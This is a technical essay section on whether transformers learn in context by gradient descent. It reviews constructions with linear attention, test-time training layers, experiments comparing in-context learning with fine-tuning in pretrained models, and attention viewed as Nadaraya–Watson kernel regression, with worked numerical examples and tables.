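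$$D_i = D_{i-1}\,(I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top).$$

At any given position, the same $D_i$ applies to every query, but later tokens gradually erase it along the directions of their keys. In the toy example, a later token with key $(1,0)$ and $\beta = 1/2$ would halve the prompt's entry from 2.20 to 1.10.

### One attention layer as one step of regression

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights that make ordinary linear attention perform a gradient step on a real task. The prompt contains $N$ examples of a linear regression problem, and each token holds an input and its label, $(x_i, y_i)$. The loss is

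$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

The key and query matrices keep $x_i$ and discard the label. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, the error of the starting model $W_0$, and the output matrix multiplies it by $\eta/N$. The attention sum equals $-\Delta W x$, where $\Delta W$ is the change one gradient step would make to $W_0$. The test token starts as $(x_{\text{test}}, -W_0x_{\text{test}})$. After the layer, its second part is $-(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x_{\text{test}}$, and flipping the sign gives the prediction.

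Suppose the prompt has two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and the test input is $x = 3$. The true rule is $y = 2x$, so the correct label is 6. Let $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$. The values are $-2$ and $-4$, and the scores against the test input are 3 and 6, so the attention sum is $-6 - 24 = -30$. Multiplying by $0.3/2$ gives $-4.5$, so the prediction is 4.5. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since the gradient at zero is $-5$, the new slope is $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, and $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$.

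The layer applies the same operation to the example tokens, replacing each label with the part that the model does not yet predict. A second identical layer therefore operates on these remaining errors.

| | Slope reached | Remaining errors on the examples | Prediction for $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| After two layers | 1.875 | 0.125 and 0.25 | 5.625 |

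If the second layer used the original labels again, it would repeat the first step and overshoot to a prediction of 9. This construction and plain association first differ at the second step.

### What training found in small transformers

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, each with 10 examples of 10-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with one gradient step at the best fixed learning rate. They also compared the weights themselves, which gives better evidence about the mechanism than comparing outputs. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer with the same loss.

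Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. Their behavior matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer by

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. For small $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most, which helps the later steps converge.

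A single softmax head could not match one gradient step in their tests. Two softmax heads did much better, and their trained weights suggest that they work together to approximate linear attention. For small scores $s$, $e^s$ is about $1 + s$, so subtracting a head with the opposite scores removes the constant 1 and leaves something close to linear attention. For example, when $s = 0.1$, $e^s - e^{-s} \approx 0.2003$, while the linear version gives $2s = 0.2$. The two heads still had difficulty reaching the loss of gradient descent.

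The token format matters too. In text, a question and its answer occupy different tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer seems to have copied each label next to its input. The researchers could only get this copying to work with a softmax in that layer.

Several groups then proved that one layer of linear attention can do no better on such problems than a gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal weights for labels without noise. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions and the prompt has $n$ examples, the best layer multiplies the gradient by $n/(n+d+1)$, so it takes smaller steps when it has fewer examples. In 10 dimensions, this factor is about 0.48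 with 10 examples and about 0.99 with 1,000.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses *preconditioned* gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. With 10 examples and variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, the step sizes are about 0.20 in the first direction and 0.63 in the second. Training has thus stored information about typical prompts in the weights.

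Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove a similar result for noisy labels. The ideal predictor in their setting is ridge regression, which involves inverting a matrix. A single linear-attention layer can't do that, and the closest it can get is one gradient step. They also show that the best layer still takes a gradient step on linear regression when the labels come from a random neural network, so the algorithm seems to reflect the limits of the architecture more than the task. They report that Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches the optimum under idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

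The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues prove that $L$ layers with a restricted form of weights perform exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. For two layers, they find the best weights of this form if the matrices are also assumed to be symmetric. For more layers, they identify only critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. These points need not be optimal, and training need not end at them.

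All these models were trained directly on regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict the next element of sequences from simulated physical systems. A single linear-attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. A six-layer model was harder to interpret, but a formula with 16 parameters per head could replace the 3,200 trained ones.

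They also studied complete transformers with softmax attention. A linear layer could replace any single attention layer after the first with little loss of accuracy, provided the inputs had high enough dimension. The first layer stayed strongly nonlinear, as one would expect if it copies neighbouring tokens together. When they gave the models regression problems, this copying made the predictions worse because it joined each label to the next, unrelated input as well as to its own. These results concern small models and synthetic data, and researchers have had to test pretrained language models separately.

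Later work covers more kinds of problem and more gradient steps. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) analyses a one-layer model that writes each intermediate estimate of the regression weights as a new token and reads it back for the next step, so extra steps need no extra layers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) moves from regression to classification and keeps the softmax. It trains a single layer to imitate one gradient step, then applies that layer repeatedly to form a deeper model.

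### Layers that update their weights by design

Some newer models make the weight update explicit. A *test-time training* layer contains a small network whose "fast" weights change as the model processes the prompt. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the basic version. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that brings the small network's output for the token's key closer to the token's value, then applies the updated network to the query. The model's other weights stay fixed after training. DeltaNet is the special case where the small network is one matrix and the loss is the squared error.

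In such a model, a prompt changes weights by gradient descent on a loss that ties keys to values, not on a loss for the user's task. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes the key-value loss, which determines these weight updates, from the task loss, which is used only during training, to adjust the slow weights that produce the keys and values.

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested whether these layers work by memorising key-value pairs. They retrained a language model from scratch with every inner step reversed, so that the layer moved away from its stated goal. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.19 with the reversed steps and 16.43 with the normal ones. An image classifier also did slightly better with reversed steps (79.61% against 79.34%), while a model that generates new views of a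 scene did slightly worse. In a separate test on trained models, taking more inner steps per update lowered the inner loss but worsened task performance.

The form of the loss helps explain the reversal result. The tested models use $-v \cdot f(k)$, where $f$ is the small network. Moving up this loss is the same as moving down it with $-v$ in place of $v$, and training can supply $-v$ by flipping the sign of the value weights. The experiment therefore shows that "descent" means little when the targets are learned. It does not test layers that correct a squared error. In the regression experiments, the task supplies the labels, so one can check whether the layer moves its predictions towards them.

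Liu and colleagues also prove that any such layer can take the form of linear attention if its small network ends in a matrix without a bias. But in their general formula, the functions that transform queries and keys change with every token, so the prompt does not produce a fixed matrix as it does in plain linear attention. Updating only the last matrix removes this problem and lowered perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing the layer all the way to plain linear attention raised perplexity slightly above the original, to 16.80.

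Other recent designs change what the layer learns to predict. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the hidden state at the next position as the target. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) stores each token's value under the previous token's key. Both changes bring the inner loss closer to the next-token prediction that the whole model performs. *ParaTTT* (2026) updates several layers of the small network and supports both kinds of write, those that only add outer products and those that correct what the weights already return.

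Test-time training layers often replace attention entirely. *Select-TTT* (2026) identifies two barriers to their use: pretraining such models from scratch is costly, and token-by-token updates are slow on parallel hardware. An ordinary pretrained transformer uses softmax attention, so its prompt has no exact counterpart to $W_P$.

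## Testing whether language models learn in context by gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) treated the softmax attention of pretrained language models as approximately linear, and argued from this in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning". They claimed that worked examples in a prompt change a model's behavior much as a little training on the same examples would.

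This claim goes further than the regression results, in which the layer took gradient steps on a small linear model that it represented internally. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) call Dai's version the strong correspondence and point out that the two lines of work use "gradient descent" for different things.

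### From examples to a weight update

Without the softmax and the scaling factor, the examples add the matrix $W_P$ from the previous section to each head. Dai and colleagues write it in terms of the example tokens' hidden states $x'_i$:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top.$$

They call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" by analogy with the error signals in the dual form of a trained layer, but these values aren't necessarily errors on a task.

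Dai and colleagues then write a fine-tuned head in the same approximate form. If $X$ holds the hidden states of the remaining context, and training changes the key and value matrices by $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$, the head computes

$$(W_V + \Delta W_V)\,XX^\top (W_K + \Delta W_K)^\top q,$$

which is again $W_C q$, the output from the context alone, plus some matrix times $q$. They take this as a sign that both methods perform gradient descent. I don't think it is one, because any change to these weights, including a random one, gives the same form. The two added matrices also behave differently. Every term that fine-tuning adds contains $XX^\top$, so its effect depends on the remaining context and vanishes if there is none. The prompt's $\Delta W$ doesn't involve $X$ at all.

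The algebra is correct for linear attention but gives little support to the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues call their analysis qualitative and acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way. Most of the support has to come from their experiments.

### How Dai and colleagues compared the two

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks: four on sentiment or subjectivity (SST2, SST5, MR and Subj), one on news topics (AGNews) and one on whether one statement follows from another (CB). Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices, with one step per example, in the order the examples appeared in the prompt. The examples and the learning rate were chosen by validation accuracy.

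They compared the two methods with four measures:

- *Rec2FTP* takes the test items that fine-tuning corrected, meaning that the model got them wrong before fine-tuning and right after it. The score is the share of these items that in-context learning also got right.
- *SimAOU* compares changes in the attention output at a test item's last token. It is the cosine similarity between the change from in-context learning and the change from fine-tuning, averaged over layers.
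- *SimAM* is the cosine similarity between the two sets of attention scores, before the softmax, on the test item's own tokens.
- The *Kendall coefficient* compares two rankings of the example tokens. One ranks them by the attention they get in the prompt, and the other by how well their queries, recorded during fine-tuning, match the test token's query. It runs from −1 to 1.

| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline (1.3B, 2.7B) |
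|---|---|---|---|
| Rec2FTP | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| SimAOU | 0.186 | 0.225 | random change: 0.002, −0.001 |
| SimAM | 0.442 | 0.434 | model before fine-tuning: 0.338, 0.355 |
| Kendall coefficient | 0.193 | 0.214 | random attention: 0.000, 0.000 |

All four results are in the direction Dai and colleagues predicted, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Rec2FTP is high partly because in-context learning got most items right. On SST2, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples and 92.7% with them, so the examples must have corrected at least 75% of its original errors. Rec2FTP was 91.8%, but it would have been about 75% or more even if fine-tuning had corrected a random selection of those errors.

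A SimAOU of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78° between the two changes, where 90° would mean no relation. The two methods also differed in accuracy. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model scored 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use the analogy to improve attention. Gradient descent often works better with *momentum*, which adds a decaying average of earlier gradients to each step. They treated the values as gradients and added a decaying sum of earlier values to the attention output:

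$$o_t = \mathrm{Attn}(q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \eta^{\,t-i}\, v_i, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

They trained two models of 350 million weights, one with this term and one without. With the term, perplexity on texts of 1,024 tokens fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. This result is interesting for model design but is weak evidence about mechanism. The new term gives recent tokens more influence, which Dai and colleagues say was already known to help language modelling, so the term could help even if attention values have nothing to do with gradients.

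### Problems with the similarity measures

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3B model and found faults in two of the measures. For SimAOU, Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose that in-context learning adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another, $r'$, both $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and the measured changes are

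$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. That is higher than either average in the original paper. Real changes need not be this large, so the example shows only that such a score can arise by accident. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

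SimAM has a different problem, which is that it compares the attention scores themselves, and most of these may be the same before and after learning. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead, and the average similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

They also introduced a much better baseline than random vectors. A transformer with random weights can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning can't come from a learning algorithm that it acquired in pretraining. They tested one fully untrained model, and one that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at input and output) and layer normalisation. These are averages over the five tasks they report:

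| Corrected measure | Trained | Untrained | Only embeddings and normalisation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

On attention outputs, pretraining made no difference to the similarity or slightly lowered it. This is strong evidence that SimAOU doesn't detect what Dai and colleagues wanted it to. On attention scores, the trained model was clearly ahead of an untrained one on three tasks and level or behind on the other two. The comparison also leaves out AGNews, where the trained model had its highest scores on both measures (0.18 and 0.50). Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models do at least as well is therefore too strong for attention scores.

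These objections to the measurements remove much of the evidence for the strong correspondence, but they do not show that it is false. Deutch and colleagues note that the measures could fail to detect a looser correspondence, in which only some layers perform gradient descent.

### Gradients need information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also object to the conclusion itself. When a model reads a prompt, the change at layer 5 can depend only on what layers 1 to 5 compute. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 starts from the loss at the end of the network and passes back through every layer above, so it depends on information that isn't available at layer 5 during a single forward pass. Deutch and colleagues cite a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues in which a transformer simulates the backward pass of a smaller one, but say they know of no sign that real models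 do this.

They tried to repair the account with *layer-causal gradient descent*. This method treats each layer as if it were the last, turns its output directly into a next-token prediction, and uses the prediction's error to update only that layer.

| Average over six tasks | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.267 | 0.336 |
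| Original SimAM | 0.435 | 0.283 |

The layer-causal version came closer to in-context learning on both corrected measures, except on AGNews. It also beat the untrained models, clearly on attention scores but mostly by a small margin on attention outputs. But its gradients were much larger than ordinary ones, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this caused the improvement. It also doesn't closely approximate ordinary fine-tuning, since the two methods' changes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most tasks.

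### From toy models to LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, begin with a difference in training between toy models and language models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models on the regression task itself, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning while learning to predict text. The regression results therefore don't show that pretraining on text produces weights that implement gradient descent.

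I find this convincing, but one supporting argument, based on sparsity, is weaker. In the regression construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, whereas Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real model. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. Rotating those coordinates can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries without changing the function the layer computes. The comparison is therefore evidence against that particular set of weights, not against every way of implementing gradient descent.

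They next argue that if two learning methods are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning is known to be sensitive to order. This rules out an exact match between the two. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time, which makes fine-tuning depend on order too.

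Shen and colleagues had also tested optimisers that take the examples in sequence. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied much more across orders with in-context learning than after fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the examples and first measured the effect of order after 20. This effect shrank as training went on, so the experiment provides little evidence about the single pass that Dai and colleagues used.

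Finally, they compared the full predictions of LLaMA-7B on four tasks, with one to eight examples. One measure was how many of the ten most likely next tokens two methods shared. In-context learning and fine-tuning shared fewer than two in-context runs with the same examples in a different order. The gap from in-context learning was similar when they trained only the value matrix of one layer, to imitate an update to a smaller internal model.

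This shows that in-context learning was not equivalent to any of the fine-tuning runs Shen and colleagues tried. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because most pairs of fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training lengths also shared few top tokens. Shen and colleagues could not search all the parts of the network that might serve as the internal model, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

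They also found that fine-tuning needed far more data than in-context learning. Its accuracy on AGNews was 42% with 8 examples. With 512 examples it was 69%, comparable to in-context learning with only a few. They suggest that examples in a prompt help a model recognise a task it already knows from pretraining.

### What each method generalises to

Later experiments compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by what a model can do with the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, each fictional celebrity's name came before the description, and in the test the model had to supply the name given the description. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning,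 it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had appeared as the answer during training.

In-context learning also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The advantage was smaller for reversed comparisons between nonsense words and nearly disappeared when the model had to infer the properties of a category from a single fact about it. Fine-tuning could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write inferences from the training data and added them to the training set, fine-tuning improved greatly and sometimes overtook in-context learning. They tested only one model, which is now old, but note that other researchers had documented the main effects in several other models.

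*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite ranking for grammar. It gave 18 open models example strings from artificial languages, then tested whether they assigned a higher probability to grammatical strings than to strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 512 examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. On languages with altered rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only when the change was small.

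These results are compatible, because recalling a fact in a new direction and learning the statistics of a grammar are different tasks. In both studies, though, the same data had different effects depending on how the model received it. Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and in-context learning gave less similar estimates of which strings were likely as the number of examples grew. Repeating the examples helped fine-tuning but harmed in-context learning, possibly because the repetitions used up space in the prompt. If a prompt acted like a training run, we would expect repetition to help in-context learning too.

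### A weight change that ordinary training misses

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the attention outputs of Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models when fine-tuned on examples and when given the same examples in a prompt. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones. They then added a stage before ordinary fine-tuning that trained the model to reproduce, without the examples in its prompt, the attention outputs it had produced with them.

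With four examples of the SST2 sentiment task, Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% when the examples were in its prompt, 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.4% after both stages. The extra stage raised accuracy on almost all the tasks reported for this model and number of examples, but lowered it from 31.8% to 27.9% on one set of news articles.

The training changed only low-rank updates to the attention matrices, so a small weight change can reproduce some of a prompt's effect, even though ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples doesn't produce that change. The results support, at least approximately, the claim that a weight change can imitate a prompt, but they count against the claim that gradient descent on the task would make that change. The term "implicit finetuning" conflates these two claims.

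### Where the question stands

The strong correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent is probably false as a general description of language models. The original measurements behind it don't hold up well, and in-context learning and fine-tuning produce different predictions and generalise differently. Researchers still cite it, however. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) lists work by Dai and colleagues among studies that "establish" in-context learning as an implicit optimisation process.

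Weaker versions of the gradient-descent hypothesis remain open, such as the possibility that some layers take gradient-like steps on a small internal model. Dherin and colleagues report that the weight changes they derive from a prompt align closely with those of explicit fine-tuning. Some rival accounts don't involve gradients. Genewein and colleagues, for example, use a Bayesian account, as does *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

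Even the regression results are disputed. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on in-context regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed, which suggests they had learned something specific to their training data instead of a general algorithm. However, the best layers that Ahn and colleagues derived also store information about typical prompts in their weights, so a layer could take gradient steps and still do badly on unfamiliar prompts.

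## Attention as kernel regression over the prompt

Softmax attention has the same form as a method that statisticians used long before transformers. In 1964, Nadaraya and Watson each proposed predicting the output for a new input $x$ by averaging stored outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble $x$. For stored pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the *Nadaraya–Watson estimator* is

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_m K(x, x_m)}.$$

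The function $K$, known as a *kernel*, scores how similar two inputs are, and predicting this way is a form of *kernel regression*. Now put the query in place of $x$, the keys in place of the stored inputs and the values in place of the stored outputs, and let $K$ be $\exp(q \cdot k)$:

$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m)}.$$

This is the attention formula without the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the match is exact. Every token the head attends to, in the prompt or the rest of the context, supplies one stored pair.

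In the toy example, the prompt and context tokens have similarities of 3 and 1 to $q$, so the estimator again gives them weights of $3/4$ and $1/4$. The gate is the prompt's share of the total similarity, $3/4$.

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive the same formula from least squares. For a given query, look for the single vector $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)\,\lVert v_i - m\rVert^2.$$

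Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = o(q)$. The head therefore fits a constant to the stored values separately for each query, with different weights each time.

A weighted average always lies within the range of the stored values, so this estimator cannot extrapolate. In the regression prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and test input 3, the correct label is 6. A softmax head with the inputs as keys and the labels as values predicts about 3.9, and no kernel with positive weights can raise the prediction above 4. One gradient step predicted 4.5. This limit may be part of why a single softmax head could not match gradient descent in the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues.

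### How attention differs from a textbook kernel

The most common textbook kernel is the Gaussian, which depends only on the distance between two inputs. The attention kernel is a Gaussian with two extra factors:

$$e^{q\cdot k} = e^{\lVert q\rVert^2/2}\; e^{-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/2}\; e^{\lVert k\rVert^2/2}.$$

The factor with $\lVert q\rVert$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the total, but the factor with $\lVert k\rVert$ remains and gives extra weight to tokens with long keys. With a plain Gaussian kernel, the toy prompt would get 62% of the weight for $q$ instead of 75%, and 15% for $q'$ instead of 25%.

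If all keys have the same length, the extra factor cancels too. Engineers rescale queries and keys to a fixed length to stabilise the training of large models, and Wang, Shi and Fox use this cancellation to explain why the rescaling makes attention a proper local average. The choice of length still matters. If 128-dimensional queries and keys had length one, with the usual division by $\sqrt{128}$, no token could get more than 1.2 times the weight of any other, so the head could hardly favour one token over another.

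A Gaussian kernel usually has a *bandwidth*, a distance beyond which stored examples get little weight. Statisticians choose it, often by testing several values. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that for vectors of length one, the bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. Ordinary attention has no separate bandwidth setting, because the lengths of queries and keys have the same effect and the model learns them in training. The effective bandwidth also varies between tokens, since their queries differ in length. For example, doubling the toy query to $(2,0)$ raises the prompt's share from 75% to 90%.

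The similarity function is also learned during training. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which measures distance between the inputs as given, with attention, which uses the outputs to learn which input features matter. Because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ, the kernel is asymmetric in the hidden states. Token A's query can match token B's key strongly while B's query matches A's key only weakly. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn any kernel in a broad class of asymmetric kernels.

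### Which kernels work in training

In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained transformers with four kernels, testing each kernel both with separate query and key matrices and with one shared matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric. They measured BLEU on German–English translation (higher is better) and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared matrix |
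|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $q\cdot k$ | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Squared, $(q\cdot k)^2$ | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The exponential and Gaussian kernels performed about equally well, so the extra weight on long keys doesn't seem to matter much for performance. Sharing the matrix also reduced performance only slightly. So although trained heads are asymmetric, these small models did not depend on the asymmetry.

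The linear kernel probably failed because its weights can be negative, so the head can end up dividing by a sum close to zero. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does train without that division. Tsai and colleagues attribute the squared kernel's weaker results to its finite number of features. But squaring the product also gives a key and its exact opposite the same weight, which alone could explain the difference.

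Tsai and colleagues also split the kernel into a product of two similarities, one for content and one for position. A model with this kernel reached a perplexity of 24.28 on Wikipedia text, compared with 30.97 for one that added position vectors to word vectors, as in the original transformer. An example's similarity to the query can therefore depend on its position in the prompt as well as its content.

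Some classical kernels are exactly zero beyond a certain distance. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* derives several forms of sparse attention from them. With such a kernel, a prompt could have no effect on some tokens, whereas softmax always gives it some weight.

### A weight matrix with infinitely many columns

Linear attention lets us collect a prompt into one matrix because the query enters only through a dot product. The exponential kernel is also a dot product, but of much longer vectors. If queries and keys are single numbers, define

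$$\phi(x) = \left(1,\; x,\; \frac{x^2}{\sqrt{2!}},\; \frac{x^3}{\sqrt{3!}},\; \dots\right).$$

Then $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = 1 + qk + (qk)^2/2! + \dots = e^{qk}$. For longer vectors, $\phi$ also contains an entry for every product of coordinates. This *feature map* gives softmax attention a dual form with the same formula as normalised linear attention. The prompt adds a vector and the matrix $M_P = \sum_{j\in P} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top$ to what the head stores.

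$M_P$ is the same for every query, but it has infinitely many columns. Keeping only the early terms gives a finite approximation. In the toy example, the terms for $q$ are $1 + 1.10 + 0.60 + 0.22 + \dots$, which add up to 3. Stopping after the linear term gives 2.10 instead. For $q'$, it gives $-0.10$ instead of $0.33$, which makes the attention weight negative. For a head with 128 dimensions, keeping all products of up to three coordinates already requires 366,145 columns.

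No finite set of features can reproduce the exponential kernel exactly for all queries and keys. With $r$ features, the matrix of similarities between any set of queries and keys has rank at most $r$, but the exponential kernel's matrix of similarities among $n$ distinct vectors has rank $n$, for every $n$. An ordinary transformer still represents $M_P$ exactly, because it stores the prompt's keys and values, from which it can compute $M_P\,\phi(q)$ for any query $q$.

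Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use the feature map to extend the gradient-descent account to softmax attention. They prove that the head's output equals the prediction of a model $f(x) = W\phi(x)$ after one gradient step on

$$L = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i \cdot W\phi(k_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This avoids the linear approximation that Dai and colleagues needed. However, Ren and Liu call $D$ a constant, although by their own definition it is the sum of the unnormalised attention weights, which depends on the query. In the toy example it is 4 for $q$ and $4/3$ for $q'$. The theorem therefore trains a different model for each query, which makes it a per-token equivalence. As with linear attention, the loss also contains no prediction error.

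*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) nevertheless cites the theorem as confirmation that in-context learning under softmax attention is equivalent to gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) handles the normalisation more carefully. For inputs of length one, it describes attention as a gradient step whose learning rate depends on both the examples and the query.

### Constant, linear and nonparametric fits

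If the rest of the context is fixed, a prompt's effect at one head is a function from the query to a shift in the head's output. To replace the prompt, we have to fit that function. A steering vector fits it with a constant, and a fixed matrix fits it with a linear function. Attention fits it nonparametrically, keeping every key-value pair instead of summarising the pairs in a fixed number of parameters, so its memory grows with the prompt.

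In the toy example, every shift is the gate times $(-1,2)$. The table compares the gate with least-squares fits to the five queries from $(-2,0)$ to $(2,0)$. The fits exclude the query $(-5,0)$.

| Query | Prompt | Constant vector | Fixed matrix | Matrix plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 0) | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
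| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The matrix alone does worse than the constant vector, because a linear function must return zero for a zero query and opposite shifts for opposite queries. Together, the matrix and vector fit the five queries closely, but for $(-5,0)$, where the prompt has almost no effect, they push the output in the wrong direction. A good fit on one set of tokens is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on tokens with very different queries.

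The kernel view also suggests that a steering vector should work well when tokens have similar contexts and their queries lie close together relative to the bandwidth, because those tokens get nearly the same weights and so nearly the same shift. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific steering falls between a constant vector and a full matrix, because it fits one direction with a strength that varies with the hidden state.

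Wang, Shi and Fox place many attention-like layers in one framework. Each layer fits a function from keys to values, then applies it to the query. The layers differ in how they weight the stored pairs, what kind of function they fit, and how they find the fit. Linear attention approximates linear least squares by ignoring overlap between keys. Suppose the key $(1,0)$ has the value 1 and the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ has the value 0. When the query is the second key, linear attention returns 0.8, while least squares returns the stored value, 0.

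Softmax attention doesn't correct for overlap either. Repeating the toy prompt token raises its total share for $q$ from $3/4$ to $6/7$, although the copy contains no new information. The same repetition would not change a curve fitted exactly through the stored pairs.

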